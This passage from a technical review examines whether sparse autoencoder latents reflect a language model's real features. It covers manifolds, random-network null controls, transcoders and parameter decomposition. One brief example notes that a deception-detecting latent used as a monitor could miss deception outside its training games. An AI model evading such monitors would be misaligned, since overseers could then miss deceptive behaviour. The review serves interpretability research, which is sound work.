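Manifolds could make latents unstable between runs, but common measures might not detect it. If two runs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced latents, each latent in one run is at most half a gap, or about 26°, from the nearest latent in the other. Their cosine similarity is therefore at least 0.90, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. Even with four latents, it would be at least 0.71. Tiled circles would therefore count as stable, although surfaces and curves that bend through many dimensions could produce larger mismatches.

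For direct evidence, Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on Llama. The decoder directions matched only weakly, as did the latents' activities on random text, but the activities matched strongly on inputs from a single manifold. They infer that SAEs share the geometry of a concept even when they don't share latents. But they acknowledge that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve that geometry in some form. Some of the agreement therefore follows from good reconstruction, and the agreement doesn't show that manifolds caused the latents to differ.

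Some of the earlier problems also arise without curves, as in the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues and of Song and colleagues.

The argument about steering is that pushing activations along one straight direction takes them off the curve. On the weekday circle, adding Tuesday's direction to the point for Monday gives a point in the direction halfway between the two days, 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Getting to Tuesday would also require reducing the Monday component. Leaving the curve may explain some steering failures, but Engels and colleagues' weekday experiments with Mistral showed that it isn't always harmful. Bhalla and colleagues didn't compare steering along a manifold with steering by a single latent, so the size of the effect is unknown.

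*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's account of its own work, describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. They are labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are informative, but neither shows that the latents belong to one continuous scale. Goodfire also says that grouping latents after training probably isn't the most efficient way to find manifolds, and that it is developing new architectures to find them.

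### Dictionaries built for geometry

Even SpaDE's prototypes, which are points rather than directions, can fail to separate curved variables. If an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, a prototype close to the data stands for a combination of values, such as a hot Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such prototypes can't also lie close to the separate manifolds for temperature and weekday, at least when the manifolds occupy perpendicular subspaces and both variables are always present.

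*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses small subspaces as the basic units of a dictionary. Its method groups directions into blocks and treats the activities in each block as a vector whose entries can be negative. Two of the method's three versions keep the k blocks with the longest vectors. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the choice of blocks. To represent a circle, the method therefore only has to find the right plane, and the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary.

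On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching blocks reconstructed 93 to 97% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with about 53% for single latents in a TopK SAE. Much of this gap comes from the test, since one direction can account for at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle. The data also had the form the method assumes.

The results on InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, are more informative because researchers already knew it has separate neurons for curves at different orientations. A single block responded to every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the orientation changed. Fel and colleagues say that splitting this loop among many SAE latents is an artefact of the method. Yet InceptionV1's neurons split orientation in a similar way, and the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Splitting a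 variable this way can therefore be part of how a network computes, as well as a side effect of using an SAE.

Fel and colleagues also trained blocks on the vision model DINOv3. They compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to describe an activation, counting bits for the list of active blocks, their activities, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. In the version with the clearest result, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks that were allowed 16 dimensions used about three on average. The researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size, and they suspect that blocks would suit language models less well.

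**Squared projections.** Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that add up squared projections, for example

z = (u·x)² + (v·x)²

If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle, z is the squared distance from the centre. This distance is the same at every point on the circle, so one latent can detect the whole circle, and any other such pair in the plane would give the same z. The drawback is that squaring loses the sign of x, since the autoencoder reconstructs the products of pairs of entries in x, which are the same for x and −x.

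The researchers tested the method on a small Qwen 3.5 language model. Latents that combined several squared projections gave better reconstructions than latents with only one. When the researchers limited the total number of projections the latents could use, five dimensions captured most latents well. Without the limit, most latents spread over nearly all the available dimensions. The low-dimensional shapes are therefore weaker evidence about the network, because they appeared only under the limit.

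Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. They suggest that if different autoencoders recover the same structure in different ways, it matters less which decomposition is true than which is easiest to interpret. They leave it to future work to test whether removing these latents changes the model's behaviour.

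*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that chooses latents one at a time. At each step, it finds the direction that best matches what remains of the input, then subtracts the remainder's projection onto that direction. The new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen.

This design is meant more for hierarchies than for curves. It suits a network in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. On artificial data with this structure, it preserved the relationships within and between levels better than the other SAEs tested.

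The more flexible encoder can also fit patterns that aren't features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, and varies how many dimensions the features share to change how much they interfere with one another. As interference increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit SAEs explained more but matched the true features less well.

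## Would equally good-looking features appear if there were nothing to find?

The SynthSAEBench results show that a good score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features. But they can run the same method on a null control, a system that lacks the structure they are looking for, and see whether the score drops.

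In 2009, neuroscientists used a dead salmon as a null control. They put it in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some small regions of its brain appeared to predict the situations. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods, including SAEs, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

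A score is evidence of learned structure only if it is more likely when that structure is present than when it is absent. If SAEs score 0.9 on both a trained network and a random one, the score is no evidence that the trained network learned anything, however sensible the labels look. What a control can test depends on what it removes. Randomizing the network's weights removes everything it learned but keeps the text it reads, while using random directions in the SAE's dictionary removes part of what the SAE learned but keeps the trained network.

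### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- The model as it was before training.
- The model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
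- The same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place.

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

The interpretability scores came from a language model, which described each latent using the passages that activated it most. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent vectors scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar. The interpretability gap was wider in smaller models.

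The score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only four active latents and twice as many latents as the model has dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as the much larger standard SAEs, even though its reconstructions were clearly worse.

The latents did differ in another way. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

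H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on the first token, and so on. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in random ones it stayed low. Typical latents from random models responded to "trainers", "papers" or "Stark". The automatic label for the "Stark" latent was about people or entities with authority, although its top examples included Starkville and Tony Stark. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

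Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 with a random version of their one-layer transformer. They found that many of its latents responded to a single token, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. Researchers brought this up in an online thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, after Heap and colleagues' results came out. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label because "active on this word" is a simple rule. Another blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that SAE latents from random networks are much worse than those from trained ones.

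### Structure that a random network passes on

A network with random weights still processes real text. Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs do well on it, and the first is that the network preserves structure already in its input. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a sparse code. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

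Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer W changes the dictionary directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse code the same, so a latent for "trainers" could still appear after the layer. This argument is exact only for linear layers, although a small simulation suggests that a random MLP has a similar effect.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through an untrained MLP and trained SAEs on the results. Before the MLP, the sparse data was much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a sparse code, but afterward the difference was small. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP. The team leaves open which explanation matters more in transformers. The second seems to explain the reconstruction scores better than the labels, because sparsity that a network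 adds to noise has no connection with particular words. The near-chance labels in the control with inconsistent vectors also suggest that good labels depend on each word having a stable vector.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test for separating what a network learned from what was already in its input. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculate

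p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to linear probes, which are simpler than SAEs. Probes for whether a film review was positive scored well above chance at every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

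A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The trained token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and still gave about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added something. The geographical information was real, but most of it was already available from the names. A comparison with random guessing would have wrongly credited all of it to the later layers.

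### When the true features are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from an average of 20 active features. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the average number active. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

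When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

They then made some features thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what SAE researchers see in language models. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

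This is strong evidence that explained variance can't establish whether a dictionary has found the true features. It is weaker evidence about how many features SAEs miss in language models, because the feature directions in the artificial data were unusually crowded. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, the coherence guarantee would cover at most five active features here, not 20. TopK succeeded in the easier setting, so the problem was solvable there and the other three failed because of their design or training.

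High explained variance doesn't even require a sum of several features. *stefanhex's Shortform* describes grouping a language model's activations into clusters and replacing each activation with the centre of its cluster. This method, which is like an SAE with one active latent, explained 72–87% of the variance. The post raises the possibility that SAEs do well simply because activations form clusters.

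### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
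- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two tests besides reconstruction and automatic labelling. Sparse probing looks for the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

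For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, a baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Some baseline latents even seemed abstract, such as one for words expressing kindness and positive traits. The team concludes that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

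The headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for sparse probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing (0.73). No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Because there were only three seeds, the nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good.

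The soft-frozen decoder, which accounts for the most striking results, is also far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. At that limit, the decoder direction is

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose. If u points almost along a real feature, the latent has a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely when to activate the latent, so a sensible label isn't surprising.

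Korznikov and colleagues reply that a particular feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random starting direction. Their argument rules out a close match but not the large partial overlap. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cut explained variance to 0.69, sparse probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, but even this limit allows a learned component of about 0.31.

The frozen decoder is a stricter test of whether individual directions matter. Its sparse probing score is close to the trained SAE's, possibly because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents. Among that many candidates, some will fit by chance, as with the salmon. Its causal editing score is much lower, at 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and always preserve the others. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between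 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as an edit that changed nothing, so those results are weak evidence about whether learned directions help.

### Weak tests and meaningless latents

If a trained SAE and a random baseline get the same score, the latents may be equally poor, or the test may be unable to distinguish them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives good reason to suspect the tests. When Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, sparse probing results varied enough that two single scores would need to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although averaging over three seeds reduces the noise. Two other standard metrics got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished four similar SAE designs.

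The controls therefore show that good labels and accurate reconstructions don't prove an SAE found what a network learned, and that a good average benchmark score doesn't prove individual decoder directions are correct. They don't show that latents from trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues reject that conclusion, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. A latent that responds to many different words with a common meaning is still evidence of something learned, since Heap and colleagues found such latents only in the trained model. Intervention results, such as those for the Arabic-script latent, don't depend on average scores.

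Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares symbols by their latents and gives rare latents more weight. A random encoder with the same number of latents, and about the same average number active, performed worse than the trained one. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the random encoder usually had far fewer active latents than its average, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set its threshold.

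In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired latents from SAEs trained with different seeds on two vision models. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations, separately removed its partner's, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs from trained SAEs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

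The result shows that latents from different trained SAEs can match in effect as well as direction. But the random decoders were unlikely to pass. Even the closest random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a trained one, so removing it would change the activations very differently from removing the trained direction.

### Beating a control isn't enough

As a control, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps each input's latent activities but assigns them to the wrong decoder directions, which makes the reconstruction worse. According to the paper, the same could happen with a learned dictionary that has no interpretable latents, so the test doesn't show that the latents have meanings.

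Even a test that rejects every control can accept wrong labels. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each SAE latent from two Pythia models with the token that most often followed when the latent was active, relative to that token's overall frequency. None of 16 artificial latents, including random directions and scrambled versions of real ones, passed the test for a strong association. Removing real latents that had passed made the model specifically worse at predicting the associated token in 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control latents with similar activity. The labels therefore carried real information, but the intervention supported fewer than half of them. Some of the others may still be correct, since the intervention could miss small effects.

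*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a random-network test a "low bar". It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should predict the answers to a chosen set of questions about the network. On this view, researchers should state the questions, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors, and check whether only one explanation fits. More data can reduce random error, but it can't help them choose between explanations that give the same answers to all the chosen questions.

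The paper illustrates this with a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that keeps only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that keeps only B. Both would beat a random control, and neither is simpler. But if researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation can't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both units.

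## Does the network compute with the features it is said to have?

Setting A and B separately gave a clear answer because the researchers already knew the network had those two units. In a language model, an SAE has to find the units first. The SAE is trained only on activation vectors, so its latents could describe the data passing through the network instead of the variables in the network's own algorithm.

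### Patterns the network ignores

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* (Heimersheim, 2024) illustrates this worry with a language model whose training text excludes Wikipedia. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format or neutral tone, because these help compress the activations. But nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to either.

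The difference could matter in practice. Suppose an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk has a latent for strategic deception, but the model's deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor that relied on the latent would catch deception in those games but could miss it elsewhere.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) distinguishes "features of the activations", which give the shortest description of what one layer holds, from "features of the model", which make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. The two can differ even in tiny networks. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but never uses the relationship between them. Its activations still lie on a curve, and an SAE could divide that curve into latents.

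In another of their examples, a layer of ten neurons approximates x². The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, so it depends on only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. That direction doesn't stand out in the neurons' activity, and an SAE would probably learn others. Here a researcher could find the direction from the output weights, but a real layer might compute thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons.

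Sparsity may also be the wrong thing to look for. In a thought experiment from the same debate, a network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from them. An SAE trained on the second half might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers use only the fifty quantities. With suitable values for these, the network could draw a unicorn without ever having seen one.

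Quantities like size and furriness are useful because they combine freely, so a few of them can describe a huge number of animals. This also makes them dense (most are active on every input), so a sparsity penalty discourages the dictionary from learning them.

One reply is that language models do many different tasks but only a few at a time. The fifty quantities would be inactive while the model was handling Latin grammar, so they would be sparse across the whole dataset. An SAE with a limited number of latents might then learn fifty shared ones rather than a thousand for particular animals.

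Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of separate features needs six. But they say the sparser dictionary might not contain the features the network uses, since the later layers could be using the pairs.

### What ablation and steering show

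One way to test this is to remove a latent's contribution (ablation) or add more of it (steering). If the output changes as expected from the latent's label, later layers must depend on something in that direction. This test can rule out a latent that has no effect on the network, but it doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's units. In the curve example, removing a latent for one stretch of the curve would change x and y, which the network uses.

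Suppose a later layer reads a quantity by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction r. Adding α units of another direction d changes the reading by

α(r·d)

If r and d have length one and are 60 degrees apart, r·d is 0.5, so a push along d has half the effect of the same push along r. Doubling α for the push along d makes the effects equal. Many directions can therefore steer this reading, including mixtures of r with unrelated directions. In the discussion of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post, someone suggested that steering was enough to show that a model uses a feature. A reply called this "not ambitious enough", because steering can't distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it.

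An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows this can happen with activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one prompt into another. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the verb, but it is 0 on all normal inputs.

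A researcher replaces the part of a singular prompt's activation, (−1, 0), that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) with the same part of a plural prompt's activation, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second number was 0 in both prompts, and changing it to 1 makes the verb plural. The diagonal therefore looks like the network's plural feature, even though the network normally handles plurals somewhere else.

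Steering also has side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that SAEs can separate concepts well as measured by correlations, and even place them in subspaces that don't overlap, but steering one concept still often changes unrelated ones. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) partly predicted these side effects in four language models before steering, using decoder directions, which latents are active together, and other measurements. These measurements predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly a latent is active.

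### The same latent in different contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing a latent has the same effect every time. Removing it always changes the activation vector along the latent's decoder direction, but later layers can turn this change into different outputs.

Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, starts from the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the model with and without the latent. It records the difference in the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. It repeats this in up to 64 contexts, then checks whether the differences all point the same way, vary within a few dimensions or have no simple shape.

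The team used three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They first studied latents that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% showed some low-dimensional pattern.

They also studied four tasks that depend on the prompt, looking at latents that were active on nearly every prompt. One task was to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and repeat the word that followed it. Across the four tasks, only three of 239 latents had effects in one consistent direction, and the method couldn't assign a shape to 159 of them.

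These latents still affected the model's performance. In a task where the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, removing nine latents of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A latent that helps with copying should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so varied effects on the output don't count against it. A consistent effect wouldn't prove that it was a unit either. The control latents came from the same dictionary, so the result shows only that the chosen latents matter more than others in that dictionary, not that this dictionary divides the computation better than another would. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

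### How to test for privilege

To test whether the network treats certain units as special, researchers would need to compare rival ways of dividing the same subspace under the same intervention. Suppose the activation vector is (4, 2) and a later layer computes

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

where a and b are the two numbers, so the output is 6. Removing a lowers it by 4, removing b lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6. The separate effects add up.

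On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector is (3, 3) + (1, −1). Removing the first part leaves (1, −1), which lowers the output by 5. Removing the second leaves (3, 3), which doesn't change it. The separate effects total 5, but removing both parts still lowers the output by 6. On the original axes, the separate effects add up to the combined effect because the network applies its nonlinearity along those axes. If the layer computed a + b instead, the separate effects would total 6 on both sets of axes, and this test couldn't distinguish between them.

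In a language model, one could take a group of latents, construct rotated, split and merged versions that span the same subspace, and remove units from each set. The better set would be the one where the effects of removing units one at a time better predicted the effect of removing several together. For a fair comparison, the sets would need to reconstruct the activations equally well, and removing their units would need to cause changes of similar size. Korznikov and colleagues gave trained and partly random dictionaries the same editing test, but the dictionaries also differed in how well they reconstructed the activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of axes.

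Another test, proposed by Heimersheim, is whether a researcher without the dataset could tell five real SAE latents from five invented ones with similar properties. In toy models, the weights visibly fit the feature directions. Some theoretical models that compute in superposition also correct small errors along those directions. If a language model did the same, its features would affect how it responds to small changes, regardless of the text the researcher used to find them.

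### Training dictionaries on what the network does

An alternative is to include the network's behaviour in the dictionary's training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced a layer's activations with an SAE's output, ran the rest of the network and minimised

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

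Here KL measures the difference between ŷ, the network's predictions with the SAE in place, and y, its original predictions. The SAE no longer has to reconstruct patterns that don't affect the output.

At one layer of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE had about 69 active latents per token, while an end-to-end SAE that degraded the model's predictions about as much had 28. An ordinary SAE therefore uses many of its latents for patterns that matter little to the predictions.

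But end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different latents and pushed the activations at later layers far from their original values. Apparently, many sets of latents could produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. A version with an added penalty for changing later activations needed about 37 active latents, agreed much better between seeds and kept those activations closer to their original values. Matching the output is evidence that a dictionary contains information the network uses, but it isn't enough to identify the network's own variables.

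A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its latents stand in for the computation between the two. This doesn't fully resolve the objection about data, because if a layer only rotated the curve of x and y values, a transcoder could divide the curve into pieces before and after the rotation and predict one set from the other. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that standard transcoders have this problem.

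*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built a replacement model by substituting the latents of a cross-layer transcoder for all of a model's MLP neurons. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million latents had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%.

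To study a particular prompt, the team adds the missing part back as error terms and keeps the attention patterns fixed. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the original output, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Interventions are a better test. The influence of one latent on another in the corrected model correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent in the real model. When the team perturbed both models, the changes one layer later were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

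The replacement can also hide steps that the original model may take. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through latents for Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed this chain into latents at the first layer. The resulting circuit is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

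### What the unexplained error implies

Reconstruction error shows that the features' account of a computation is incomplete, and the missing part can be important. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the latents involved in the refusal back to their source.

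We can't tell from the size of the error whether the dictionary needs more latents or a different kind of unit. Adding latents can also create problems. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew.

Even zero error wouldn't prove that the latents were right. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could fit its training data perfectly while computing a different function from the original network, and that the difference might appear only on unusual inputs.

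### Connections that do nothing

If the latents are the network's units, we should be able to read the connections between them from the weights. Researchers calculate each connection, called a virtual weight, by following the path from the direction one latent writes to the direction another reads. Latents in superposition share a limited number of dimensions, so some virtual weights could be accidental results of overlap. Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

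Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight can only make the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so it has little effect.

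The team measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the largest weights were not always effective. A large connection between two units is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

Rewriting the model in terms of tokens, positions and transcoder latents expanded it to 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats but still left about 50 million. Almost half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average.

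Turner and colleagues suspect that the basis is the problem, since the same model's connections can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. They suggest that in a better basis, researchers could keep only a small, helpful set of weights. Finding such a basis would be evidence that it is privileged, because rotating it would usually mix the connections and make them dense again. The transcoder latents in this model don't meet that standard, although some were polysemantic and the transcoder could have been better.

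### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition skips the activation dictionary and splits the weights themselves into parts. Goodfire argues for this approach on the grounds that dictionary methods treat each layer's weights as a black box. In the version that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced, a weight matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

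The first piece takes the dot product of its input with v₁ and writes the result along u₁. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are necessary on any one input.
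- Removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The first requirement alone leaves as much freedom as SAE reconstruction does, because infinitely many sets of pieces have the same sum. The third requirement is much stricter. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the apparently unnecessary pieces together would discard them. Removing only one changes the score, so both count as necessary under the new rule.

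Testing every combination would take too long, so the 2025 method tests random ones, including partial removals. The 2026 method also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. An SAE's training loss includes no such test.

The team applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, the pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, were about as easy to interpret and showed less feature splitting. Some pieces described attention computations spread over several heads, which has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders. The team also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. In a small follow-up on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that fine-tuning worked better after switching to a single German-specific piece.

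This is stronger evidence of use than ablating one latent at a time, because the pieces come from the network's own weights and have to hold up under many combinations of removals. It is also some evidence that the pieces are privileged, since an arbitrary rotation of them would usually make more of them necessary on each input. But the requirements don't guarantee a unique set of pieces, and the researchers aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one. The result also depends on the data, because whether a piece is necessary depends on the input. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

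### Privilege by function

A representation could also be privileged because of its role in the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for representations that many parts of a model can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes.

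The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. This direction represents how a change at that layer would affect the model's tendency to produce the token, now or later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

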